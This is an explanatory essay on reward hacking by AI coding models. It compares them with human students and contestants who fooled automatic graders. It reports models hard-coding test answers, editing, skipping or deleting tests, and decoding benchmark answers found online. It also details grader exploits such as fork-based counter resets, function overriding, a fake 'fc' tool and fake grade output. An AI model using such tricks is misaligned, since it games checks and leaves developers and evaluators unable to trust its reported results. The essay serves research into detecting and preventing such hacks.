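# Coding reward hacks by frontier AI models: familiar human tricks or new exploits?

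## What a coding reward hack is and how its origin can be judged

AI models learn to write software partly by attempting programming tasks that another program scores. A reward hack is an action that earns a high score from that program without doing what the task's author intended. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have described many such hacks, from deleting a failing test to reading the right answer from the running program's memory.

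For each hack, we can ask whether human programmers used the trick before any model did, and how this particular model came to use it. Even if humans used it first, a conclusion about where the model got it needs separate evidence.

### How a coding model learns from tests

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of mostly human-written text and code. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, lists public web pages, books, academic papers and code among the sources. The larger model was trained on 27 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in its text-only stage. A collection of that size includes manuals and working programs, and presumably forum threads where people share ways to fool automatic graders.

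In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding, the grader is the set of tests together with the code that runs them and turns the results into a score. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, developers like tests because a program costs almost nothing to run and returns the same score every time. The guide adds that models find holes more easily in a scorer that is itself a trained model. That may well be true, but a set of tests is also only an approximation of what developers want.

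Many of the tasks come from real software projects. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), the developer usually gives the model an old snapshot of a public code repository and a description of a bug. Hidden tests that fail on the snapshot and pass with the real fix determine the reward. Xiaomi used 1,568 tasks at a time with 16 attempts at each, so each update of the model used about 25,000 attempts.

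Attempts at the same task compete with one another. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm turns each attempt's reward $r$ into an advantage

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

where the mean and standard deviation come from the group of attempts at that task. Take a group of eight, with reward 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If one attempt passes, its advantage is about 2.5. If six pass, each gets only about 0.5. A lone pass on a hard task therefore moves the model a good deal, and the formula contains no term for how the attempt got its pass. Training reinforces a hack just as it would a real solution, as *Coding or Cheating?* puts it.

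### A pass without a solution

Suppose the task is to write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and the grader runs three tests:

```python
assert is_leap_year(2024) == True
assert is_leap_year(2023) == False
assert is_leap_year(1900) == False
```

The right rule takes the years divisible by 4, leaves out the century years, and puts back those divisible by 400. A function that follows the rule passes. So does this one:

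```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year == 2024
```

A leap-year function that only checks whether the year is 2024 gets every other leap year wrong, yet it passes all the tests. A function that omits the rule for years divisible by 400 also passes, though it is wrong about the year 2000. Most people would call that omission a bug that the tests missed, since the code is still an attempt at the leap-year rule. The 2024 check is a reward hack because it is written to fit the tests. A model could also leave the function alone and interfere with the grader by rewriting the tests, ending the program before they run, or changing what `==` does.

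The line is harder to draw in practice. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that on one task OpenAI's o3 often wrote code to read the answers to a set of contest problems, though the task files held no answers. METR counted these attempts as hacking but acknowledged that it was unclear what the model could have cheated with. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a simpler test in its 2025 guidance on cheating in evaluations. It says that what matters for measurement is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent. Under this test, evaluators don't have to establish what the model understood.

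The term "reward hacking" is also ambiguous in a way that matters for judging origin. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) points out that people use it both for exploiting a flawed reward during training and for cheating on a task that someone has just set. The two often go together, but a model being tested receives no reward. METR reads cheating on its tests as a sign that the model learned to cheat in training. The 2026 essay calls this one plausible explanation among several. Perhaps a model trained on sound rewards learned persistence, which then led it to cheat. Seeing a model hack a test therefore doesn't establish why it does so.

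### Whether people did it first

The human record for any given hack falls into one of four grades:

1. Ordinary programming practice. Programmers do the same thing openly in daily work, for reasons that have nothing to do with cheating.
2. A known cheat. A dated record shows people using the trick to get a pass they had not earned.
3. Known only as a legitimate tool, a joke or a security demonstration. The mechanism is on record, but no record shows anyone cheating with it.
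4. No precedent found.

The first step in judging a hack's origin is to compare dates. A human example counts as precedent only if it is older than the reports of models doing the same thing. For a particular model to have learned from it, the example must also predate the collection of that model's training text. Recent models could also have learned hacks from the many descriptions of earlier models' behavior now on the web. For example, a 2026 model could have been trained on a description of a trick that a 2025 model found through RL.

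Judging a hack's origin also depends on purpose, because a line of code that switches off a check looks the same in a testing manual, a prank repository and a student's fraudulent homework. Only the surrounding record can show what the person wanted the code for, and sometimes it contains no evidence of that. "No precedent found" is the weakest grade because it means only that a search found nothing, and a lot of cheating leaves no public trace.

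One clear, dated case is enough to establish a human precedent for a hack, regardless of how often people cheat. The people who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one case in which a person hacked the way models do. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

### How the model came to it

*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (Nishimura-Gasparian, 2024) gives three reasons why a model might hack a particular task. The model may have learned the hack from human-written data that demonstrates it. It may have found the hack by accident during RL, and training then reinforced it. Or it may have learned to hack other tasks and generalized to this one. A fourth explanation is needed for models that can read the grader, since they can work out a hack during the task from the scoring code.

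If a model inherited a hack from human text, it should be able to produce the hack before RL begins. The obvious check is to sample the pretrained model many times, since the hack may be rare at that stage. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with another AI model as the judge, and looked for 14 families of junk answer that such judges sometimes accept. Before RL, only 19 of 174,760 responses fell into any of the families, so a check of a few hundred samples would almost certainly have found none. Finding the hack shows that the model could already produce it, but not whether that ability came from a text that describes the trick or from general knowledge of programming.

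Training text can also make a model more inclined to hack without showing it how. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues further trained models on machine-written articles that described Anthropic's Claude models as habitual reward hackers but didn't demonstrate any hacks. In the largest model of one series, the rate of hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%.

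Discovery in RL depends on exploration, the trying of different actions during training. A model can improve only on attempts it has already sampled, as *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) notes, so a hack that the model never tries cannot spread. Lyu and colleagues turned this into a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts per training step, $p$ is the share of attempts that use the hack, and $a$ is the share of those that the grader accepts. Their product is the expected number of rewarded hacks per step. A loophole took off in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first loophole to take off had the highest exposure at the start, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only 6. The researchers first had to fine-tune the model to give the junk answers, because the natural rates were too low for a loophole to take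 off within 300 steps. The grader was an AI model and the problems were mathematical, so the numbers don't transfer to coding tests, though the logic should.

More attempts per training step make it more likely that a hack too rare to notice beforehand will be rewarded. Suppose a model tries a hack once in 10,000 attempts and the hack always works. At the 256 attempts per step in those experiments, it would succeed about once in 39 steps. At Xiaomi's 25,000, it would succeed two or three times per step, although each success would be a smaller part of the update.

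The best evidence that a model discovered a hack during training is a log in which the hack is missing from a large sample at the start, appears at a later step and then spreads. The starting rate alone is a poor guide. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 RL runs on programming puzzles and found that models that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach a 50% hacking rate. Other models hacked little at first, found the exploit during training and quickly came to use it more often.

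Outsiders seldom have such logs for a commercial model, but they can compare related models. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) suggests testing DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 against V3, the model it was built on. According to Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Thaman tested 13 models for *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) and found that RL was associated with more hacking. A difference in hacking between related models suggests that RL played a part, but it doesn't show whether RL found the trick or only made the model more likely to use one it already knew.

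Carry-over has direct experimental support. Nishimura-Gasparian repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on its own highest-scoring answers to four sets of hackable questions. The model then hacked 2.6 times as often on four other sets not used in the training. The questions were multiple-choice, so the task was very different from attacking a test suite. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues later found that models trained on demonstrations of harmless hacks went on to use new ones. The effect seems to depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* uses about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, and reports that OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalise a propensity to hack much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. Evidence for carry-over in a particular case would be that the model was rewarded earlier for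 a different hack and showed no sign of the new one until it was given the new task.

When a model works out a hack on the spot, the evidence is how closely the hack fits the grader, along with any reasoning the model writes down. METR found that o3 hacked more than 43 times as often on a set of tasks where it could see the whole scoring function as on another set. METR thinks seeing the code may have made the scorer easier to bypass and led o3 to consider doing so. It also allows that those tasks were harder and that the software around the model was different, so the factor of 43 doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the grader.

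A single hack can combine these routes. Hu and colleagues also gave their models simple Python problems along with the grading code, which had a vulnerability and comments describing it. One of the models trained on the pro-hacking articles noted in its scratchpad that the test function was unprotected, then wrote a replacement that always returned true. The articles had made hacking more likely, but the model found the method in the grading code. Such overwriting was very rare, with attempts in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the baseline model.

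### Why resemblance does not settle inheritance

A model's hack may match a human one line for line without being derived from it. Graders are small programs, so there are few ways to exploit them. Anyone who looks for the shortest function that passes the three leap-year tests will soon arrive at something like `year == 2024`, whether or not they have seen the trick before. Similarity between two hacks of the same grader is therefore weak evidence of copying. A shared odd detail, such as an unusual variable name or a needless step, would be better evidence.

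Research on reasoning also has trouble judging where a model's behaviour comes from. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) notes that when a model shows a new behaviour after RL, it is usually unclear whether the behaviour was absent before, merely rare, or already in the pretraining data. The study avoided this problem by using an artificial task for which all the pretraining data was known. A small model was pretrained on single steps of an invented symbol-rewriting system, then rewarded only for correct final answers. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 tries per problem. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 tries, largely by combining several steps into one valid move that had never appeared as a single step in pretraining. These shortcuts were legitimate, and RL kept the rate of invalid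 ones low, but the result makes it plausible that RL can assemble a hack from familiar pieces.

Hacks that combine familiar parts are hard to grade as familiar or new. For example, a hack might use a standard debugging feature to look inside the running program, find the expected answer there, and return it. Using the debugging feature is ordinary practice and copying an answer is a very old cheat, but the particular sequence, made to fit one scoring script, may have no precedent. It seems better to grade the parts and the whole separately, and to say how much work it took to combine the parts.

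### From accidental to deliberate hacks

The balance between the routes has probably shifted over time. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate* says that hacks used to be accidents. Narrow systems tried actions more or less at random, came across one that scored well, and kept it. The hacks were simple or took a long time to learn. The standard example is a simulated racing boat that circled to collect bonus items, and another is an evolutionary program-repair system that deleted its answer file. These systems weren't trained on human text, so they found their hacks by blind search and could not have inherited them.

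The post argues that recent models often reason about how the grader will score them and then choose the hack. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o1-preview had to make a fine-tuning script run faster. After several failures, it made the script copy a reference model and add a little random noise, so that the result looked like a trained model. The post offers two explanations. One is heavier RL, which may teach persistence and attention to evaluation as well as directly reinforcing hacks. The other is greater capability, since many of these hacks were beyond earlier models. Rogero gives newer cases. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes identified the benchmark it was being tested on, then found and decoded the answers online. METR reports that when o3 was asked whether one of its hacking plans matched the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten.

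Written reasoning of this kind is good evidence that a model adapted a hack to the grader at hand, but weaker evidence about where the idea came from. A model can arrive at a trick by reasoning even if it has also read about that trick or RL has already rewarded it repeatedly.

The origin of hacks affects how developers can guard against them. If hacks come only from human text, what people have written may limit their range. A developer could then collect the known hacks, block them, and expect few surprises apart from new combinations. If RL finds new hacks, no such list is complete. Xiaomi's engineers faced a similar problem when they had a model attack their own training tasks, with earlier hacks as examples. The model found many exploits that the engineers had not seen during training, and each round of repairs exposed more until it found none. Those exploits were new to the engineers,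 but this doesn't show that they were new to all programmers.

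## What people do when a program grades their code

Programming courses and contests used automatic graders long before language models could write code. Some students and contestants found ways to fool the graders, and several teachers and contest organisers have described what they saw. Their accounts let us compare the models with people.

### Four tricks from a beginners' course

The fullest account of ordinary students is Kratzke's *Smart Like a Fox* (2019), which covers two first-semester Java courses at the Lübeck University of Applied Sciences in the winter of 2018–19, with 113 students in one and 79 in the other. The students submitted their work to Virtual Programming Lab (VPL), a grading plug-in for the teaching platform Moodle. The stakes were low, since solving more than half of the assignments only let students sit a special test worth a 10% bonus in the written exam. Neither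 the students nor their advisers knew that Kratzke was looking for cheating, and he didn't act on the cheating he found.

Kratzke started looking after he came across a draft in which a student's program printed details of the grading machine, such as its Java version and user account. The line did nothing for the assignment and was gone from the final version. But VPL logged every draft without the students' knowledge, so he could also study experiments that never reached a final submission.

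He inspected 570 of the 3,344 submissions. Each week he picked those with the most test runs or versions and those that jumped from low scores to full marks. He also picked those with an unusual number of words like `if` and `return`, or with commands that could interfere with the grader. He chose only ten at random. He found 105 cheats and sorted them into four patterns. He explains all four with one assignment, which is to write a function `countChar` that counts how often a character occurs in a string, ignoring case.

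In 66 cases (63%), students had written the expected answers into their code, which Kratzke calls overfitting. VPL's feedback showed the test inputs and the expected results, so a student could copy them into the function, as in this shortened version:

```java
int countChar(char c, String s) {
    if (c == 'a' && s.equals("Abc")) return 1;
    if (c == '!' && s.equals("!!!")) return 3;
    return 42;
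}
```

The code returns 42 for any input that isn't in the tests. Kratzke considered limiting the number of `return` statements, but a student can get around the limit by joining several conditions with "or" before a single `return`. He recommends random test inputs instead.

In another 31 cases (30%), students avoided the technique that the teacher wanted them to practise. For example, if the assignment asks for a recursive `countChar`, which calls itself on shorter and shorter strings, a student could write a function that calls a second function, also named `countChar`, which counts in an ordinary loop. The code looks recursive and gives the right answers, but it is a reward hack because the teacher wanted recursion. Tests that check only the output won't catch it.

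In six cases (6%), the student's code called the teacher's own solution. The grader compared the student's answer with that of a reference function in the same program. If a student misspelled `countChar`, the compiler's error message quoted the line of the grader that compared the answers, which included the reference function's name, `Solution.countChar`. The student could then submit a function that only called `Solution.countChar`, and the grader would compare the teacher's answer with itself.

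The last two cases (Kratzke gives 1%, but the share is nearer 2%) targeted the grade directly. VPL takes the grade from the program's printed output, so a student could print the line `Grade :=>> 100` and end the program before the grader printed its own grade. VPL's public documentation explains the format, and Kratzke notes that a quick web search finds it.

The percentages are shares of the cheats that Kratzke found, and he warns repeatedly against using them to judge how common each pattern is. He chose most of the submissions he examined because they looked suspicious. Counting the `if` and `return` statements was also especially good at catching hard-coded answers, which may have inflated their share. And he sometimes added a check to the grader after discovering a trick, so students had less chance to repeat it. He puts the share of students who exploited the grader at about 15%, but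 the same doubts apply to that number. A safer estimate is that at least 3% of all submissions contained a cheat, assuming each of the 105 cheats was in a separate submission. The real share is probably higher, because he never looked at the other 2,774 submissions.

### Hard-coded answers in students and in models

Models also hard-code answers. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld gave models programming problems in an environment with many ways to cheat, and some of them wrote the answers to the test cases into their programs. *Coding or Cheating?* includes special treatment of test inputs in its short list of known hacks. In 2026, researchers used RL to train Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on coding tasks with exploitable graders. Hard-coding was its most common hack in one of the main environments.

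The circumstances can be similar for people and models too. Kratzke describes hard-coding as something novices often resort to when they can't solve the problem. Rogero quotes reasoning that an OpenAI model produced during training, after its code had repeatedly timed out. The model wrote that the tests only called the main function and checked its return value. Its plan was to skip the real work and report success whenever one particular algorithm received an empty input.

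Outside the classroom, hard-coding can beat an honest solution. The blog post *Hacking a ProgComp with Side Channels* describes a contest called Game of Codes that ranks programs by the number of correct answers and then by running time. An entrant who knew the test inputs could submit a program that looks up each answer in a table, which takes a few microseconds. No program that computes the answers could be faster, so the organisers have to keep the inputs secret.

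Kratzke's students were hard-coding answers in 2018, years before the reports about language models. They were first-semester beginners, which suggests that the trick takes very little knowledge and that a model that can read the tests could easily reinvent it. Kratzke didn't trace how the students learned it, though, and they were free to work in groups, so some may have copied it from others. Pretraining text must also contain many functions that return fixed values for honest reasons, such as placeholders that a programmer means to fill in later. Models could plausibly have learned hard-coding from human text or rediscovered it themselves.

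### How often people cheat when they can

METR pays human baseliners to attempt the same kinds of task as models, and only one is known to have hacked the way models do. We can't calculate a rate from this case because METR doesn't say how many attempts the baseliners made, and the systematic search for hacks it describes covers only model runs.

On rare occasions, people cheated by starting their clock late, an easier method that models can't use. METR thinks people might behave similarly to models if they had only the cleverer methods available.

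*Why don't students hack exams when they can?*, by S. Anand, an instructor in India, describes an online test that 1,114 students took at three colleges. All the checking happened in the student's own browser, so anyone who paused the page's code with the browser's debugging tools could see the right answers and enter them. Anand told the 693 students at IIT Madras that they could hack the test and were welcome to. He didn't tell the 421 students at the other two colleges.

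Anand found only one student who did it. This was the only student with full marks, and their answers were empty. Anand's method would miss a student who looked up a few answers and left the rest wrong, so there may have been more. Even so, one is strikingly low given that most of the students had permission.

Anand guesses that students may not have believed him, may have felt that it was wrong, may have been short of time, or may not have known how. The same test offers some evidence for the last guess. One question had a hidden answer box, and the page told students that finding it was part of the test. Only 94 of the 1,114 students made the box appear, and four of them answered the question. So a lack of skill or time probably explains at least part of the restraint. The student who did hack the test had shared the method with a few others but wasn't sure that they had been able to use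 it. Current coding models read unfamiliar code quickly and can use a debugger, so a lack of skill or time is hardly an obstacle for them.

Students seem to have plenty of opportunities to cheat these graders. In *Real-World Study of the Security of Educational Test Systems*, Gast, Felix and colleagues examined 11 graders that university computer science classes were using between October 2023 and February 2024. Every one had at least one security hole. Five let students' code read the reference solutions, and four let students change the sequence of steps that tested their work. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and didn't count how many students had used them.

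Occasionally somebody does exploit a weakness in the grading system, and does so extensively. In *A Post-mortem Of Hacking Automated Project Evaluation*, Anand describes a data science project that a script and several language models graded. He had gently encouraged students to hack the evaluation, meaning that they should persuade the language models to give good marks, but one student attacked his computer instead. The submitted code downloaded a second program, which edited the results files to give that student full marks and opened a connection that let the student type commands on Anand's computer. The student looked through the folders, found the results, tried out the edit by hand, and set the program to run again at every login. The program also cut the first quarter off some spreadsheets, for reasons Anand couldn't explain. He lost more than a day re-running all the evaluations.

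Another student in the course submitted code that sent the access keys for the language models to an outside database. This was mostly harmless because each key had a two-dollar spending limit.

### What contest specialists already knew

The student who edited the results file was unusual in Anand's course but would not have surprised people who run programming contests. *Security of Programming Contest Systems* (Forišek, 2006) describes a contestant who replaced part of the judging software. The judge ran each submission, then called a standard tool named `fc` to compare the output with the correct one. The contestant's program created its own program named `fc` without printing an answer, and the judge ran this false `fc` by mistake. The false `fc` copied the correct output into the contestant's file, reported no differences and deleted itself, so the judge worked normally for everyone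 afterwards.

Anand's project used GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, so the attack on his results file may not predate the first reports of language models tampering with graders. The `fc` trick is at least 18 years older than that attack.

Mareš's *Security of Grading Systems* (2021) updated Forišek's list. Mareš served on the technical committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for secondary school students. Some of the attacks he describes had circulated only by word of mouth among organisers and the people who build contest systems.

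Several of these tricks depend on a weakness in how the IOI has tested solutions since 2010. The contestant writes a few functions, and the organisers combine them with a small piece of grading code into one program. The two parts share memory, so the contestant's code can read or change anything in the grader's.

Mareš uses a guessing game as his example. The grader picks a whole number between 0 and a million, and the contestant's code may ask at most 20 times whether the number is below some value. Each answer halves the range, and $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million, so 20 questions are just enough for someone who searches properly. The grader counts the questions. A cheat can get round this with `fork`, a standard operating system command that makes a copy of a running program:

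1. The contestant's code makes a copy of the whole program, including the grader's counter.
2. The copy asks its questions, and only the copy's counter goes up.
3. The copy passes the answers back to the original and ends.
4. The original still has a counter at zero and can repeat the process.

The contestant gets as many questions as they like without finding out where the counter is or how the organisers disguised it.

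Another attack replaces a function that the grader needs. When the computer links the contestant's code with the grader, it looks for each function in those two parts before it turns to the standard library. A contestant who writes their own version of `write`, the function that sends out results, can make the grader call that version and change the verdict before it is sent. The organisers had tried to protect the grader with obscure names and a secret string in the output, which made cheating harder, but Mareš reports that they still discovered some successful attempts. He advises running the code that checks the answers in a separate process from the contestant's code.

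Contestants have also had ways to get around time limits. Linux used to measure running time by checking, at each tick of the system clock, which program was running, so a program that slept through every tick seemed to use almost no time. Forišek got this to work on an ordinary Linux machine, and a new scheduler fixed the flaw in 2007. Some contests give slower languages extra time, and Mareš shows how to get that time for a fast C++ program by hiding the compiled program inside a Python submission.

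Contestants can learn about hidden tests when a contest reports how much memory and time their program used on each one, as many do. A program can read the secret input and encode information about it in the amounts of memory and time it deliberately wastes. Mareš estimates that if memory is reported in whole megabytes up to 256 and the time limit is five seconds, a contestant could learn 13 bits about each test with each submission. That is far too little to copy the test files but enough to find out how large the inputs are. Forišek points out that a contestant can use such information to write an incorrect program that passes the given tests, and that this works especially well when every answer is yes or no. Extracting information this way resembles what the Lübeck students did with VPL's feedback, but it takes more work.

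Neither survey reports how often contestants used these attacks. Mareš calls some of the attacks he lists rather theoretical and says others had occurred in real contests. Forišek writes that many of those he lists had been attempted in practice, and that he and his colleagues had tried almost all of them on test installations. An attack's mention in either survey may therefore show only that a specialist knew it was possible. The false `fc` is better evidence of actual use, because Forišek describes what one contestant's program did.

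### Precedent, common practice and rates

The claim that people used a trick first can mean that at least one person used it, that ordinary programmers use it, or that people use it about as often as models do. These meanings are easy to confuse, and the evidence for each is very different.

The false `fc` is a precedent in the first sense, but it doesn't show that ordinary programmers would do something similar, because the contestant had to know which tool the judge called and where the system would look for it. Hard-coding answers is more likely to be common, at least among beginners, since Kratzke found 66 cases in two courses without searching most of the submissions.

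Comparing rates is much harder. Rogero reports that METR saw Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 try to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode test. No recorded human rate is close to that. But METR also found o3 hacking in only 0.7% of runs on its broader set of software tasks, which is below the 3% lower bound for the Lübeck submissions. The tasks and the ways of looking for cheats differed too much to conclude that beginners cheat more than o3. The closest to a fair comparison is with METR's baseliners, and it suggests that people hack much less, with the caveat about the clock.

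Even if a model used a hack much more often than people do, that wouldn't show that the model found it by itself, since RL can make a model frequently use a trick that people hardly ever use. A model could have read about the false `fc` in Forišek's paper, tried something similar once during training, and ended up doing it in most of its attempts.

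## Deleting, skipping or rewriting the tests

None of the four tricks that Kratzke found in Lübeck changed the tests. A coding agent, meaning a model that can run commands and edit files, can often change them because it usually works in a copy of a software project that contains both the code it has to fix and the test files. The agent can then pass by changing the tests, unless the grader restores the originals before scoring.

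### Four changes to one test

Here is a three-line test for the leap-year function. Suppose the function is wrong and reports that 1900 was a leap year.

```python
def test_century():
    year = 1900
    assert is_leap_year(year) == False
```

The `assert` line raises an error when its condition is false, so the test fails. The simplest way to get rid of the failure is to delete the file. Another is to comment out the assertion:

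```python
def test_century():
    year = 1900
    # assert is_leap_year(year) == False
```

Python ignores everything after the `#`, so the test sets a variable, checks nothing and passes. Or the agent can add a marker that tells the testing tool, here the popular pytest, to skip the test:

```python
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="fix later")
def test_century():
    year = 1900
    assert is_leap_year(year) == False
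```

Finally, it can change the expected value to match the bug:

```python
def test_century():
    year = 1900
    assert is_leap_year(year) == True
```

A reviewer who looks only at the test results might notice the first and third changes, because the number of tests drops or the summary lists a skipped test. After the other two, the results show an ordinary pass. Changing the expected value is also the most harmful of the four, because anyone who later corrects the function will make the test fail.

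### Tasks with no honest pass

Checking whether an agent passed its tests honestly can take a lot of reading. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making an honest pass impossible. It builds on two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (contest-style problems) and SWE-bench (real bugs from public code repositories). Claude Sonnet 4 altered their tests to contradict the task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, a wrong assertion is added alongside the right one, so that, for example, a function would have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

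For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the altered tests on both the real fix and the unrepaired code, and dropped any task where either passed. The final set had 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks in each version. The agents could edit the tests, but the researchers instructed them not to, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one, so the right score is zero.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. The models hacked far less often on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off version.

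Claude Opus 4 sorted the successful hacks into four types. Agents edited the tests, wrote special cases into the solution, redefined what it means for two values to be equal, or made the program count calls so that it could return a different result for the same input the second time. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing the tests made up more than 79% of the hacks by Claude models and by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix, with each type making up more than 14% of their hacks.

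One of the edits shows why these numbers need some care. An altered test for the library scikit-learn asserted that two references to the same Python class were different objects. Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed `is not` to `is` and added a comment explaining that they had to be the same object. The model was right and had corrected a faulty test, though its instructions forbade that. *EvilGenie* argues that many of the hacks in ImpossibleBench are like this, and would arguably be desirable without the instruction. *CheatBench* (2026) also notes that obviously impossible tasks can leave agents unclear about what is expected of them.

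I think the objection is partly right, given another result from Zhong and colleagues.

When agents could end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's hacking rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Many of those hacks apparently happened because the agents had no accepted way to stop. But Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less, so confusion about what to do can't explain all of them.

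### Tasks with an honest pass

Most of the problems in *EvilGenie* have correct tests, so an agent has less excuse for editing the tests. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. For each one, they gave the agent a directory containing the problem, a file for the solution, the test cases and the script that runs them. The agent could change any of these.

The researchers looked for hacks in three ways. They held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, to catch solutions that worked only on the visible ones. They had language models judge the submitted code. They also checked whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files. A person then reviewed the flagged cases.

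On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers in 0.7% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, did so in 2.1%. Only Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed or deleted test files. It did so in six cases, and none of these changes let incorrect code pass. It edited the test script once, after a failed run that it attributed to how the script handled input. The edits also removed the time limit, but its solution was correct under the original script. In the other five cases, it deleted the script after passing every test. In one of these, its initial written plan included removing the test file. The researchers suspect that it had learned in training to clean up its own test files.

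The other nine problems had defective tests. In one, any pair of numbers that meets a condition should pass, but the tests accept only (20250126, 1), which nobody could guess. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. None of the three agents edited a test.

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) used nine defective problems from EvilGenie to test whether agents would report a defect if they had somewhere to report it. Agents got a tool for sending a report to an independent authority, a written policy that prohibited editing the tests or hard-coding answers, both, or neither. Eight models attempted each problem five times in each condition, for 360 runs per condition.

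| Condition | Runs with a hack | Hard-coded answers | Edited test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85 (23.6%) | 50 | 35 |
| Reporting tool | 54 (15.0%) | 32 | 22 |
| Policy | 35 (9.7%) | 12 | 23 |
| Both | 19 (5.3%) | 4 | 15 |

The reporting tool and the policy each reduced test editing by about a third when used alone. Together they cut test editing by more than half and hard-coding by over 90%, so most of the remaining hacks were edited tests. All 19 remaining hacks came from two Gemini models. The share of problems solved stayed about the same, which suggests that agents weren't using the tool as an easy way to give up.

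The baseline rate is higher than it would be for models in general, because Gomez ran the full experiment only on models that hacked in at least 8% of their first runs. She also counted any edit to the test files as a hack, even if the submitted solution was correct. With tests known to be defective, some of those edits may have been sincere attempts to fix them.

### Current models

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) ran newer Claude models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from ImpossibleBench. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 hacked in 28% to 30% of runs, and Fable 5 in 18%. Across the five models, about two thirds of the hacks involved editing the tests.

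The newer figures count a run as honest if it reached a limit of 300 messages, so much of the apparent improvement on Opus 4.1's 50% could come from agents running out of messages. Among the runs that finished, Opus 4.8 hacked in 60% and Opus 4.7 in 88%. Fable 5's rate stayed low, at 22%.

Test editing is rarer on small tasks. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) gave seven models 20 short Python tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification, and told them not to modify the test file. The models hacked in 467 of 840 runs but edited the test file in only 27 (18 by Qwen3.7-Plus and 9 by DeepSeek V4 Pro). In the other 440, they wrote code to fit the incorrect test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never hacked these tasks, but in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) it passed 39 of 180 impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, always by special-casing and never by editing a test.

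The kind of contradiction probably explains part of the difference. A model can satisfy a single wrong expected value by adding a one-line special case to its solution. That won't work when two assertions require different outputs for the same input, and editing the test is then one of the few options left.

### What developers do with failing tests

Human programmers make all of these changes to tests, often openly. Chromium's *On disabling tests* tells developers of the open-source browser behind Google Chrome to disable a test that another change has temporarily broken, that doesn't work yet, or that can't run in a particular configuration. It gives the same advice for flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. One method it describes leaves the test out of the compiled program, so a person would have to look in the source code to learn that the test existed.

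Developers disable tests often enough for researchers to study large samples of them. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?*, traced the histories of 349 disabled tests by hand to find out why developers had disabled them. They chose that sample size to give 95% confidence with a 5% margin of error, which by the usual formula implies a pool of a few thousand disabled tests.

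Developers sometimes disable tests without a good technical reason. Testing Patterns' *Antipattern*, a short guide to bad habits in testing, describes a developer who disables a broken test so that the project's automatic checks still pass. The developer intends to fix the test later but often forgets. Parts of the software then go untested while everyone else believes the tests cover them.

Flaky tests can have a similar effect even if nobody disables them. A developer interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) warned that people start to ignore flaky tests and then introduce real bugs. Disabling a flaky test temporarily may be reasonable, but the behaviour it was meant to check still matters.

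If a project deliberately changes what a function does, the old test is wrong and someone should update or delete it. But if the test is right and the code is wrong, the same edit hides a bug. A developer who tells the team about that edit has postponed the fix, but one who makes it quietly to get a release approved has made failing code appear to pass.

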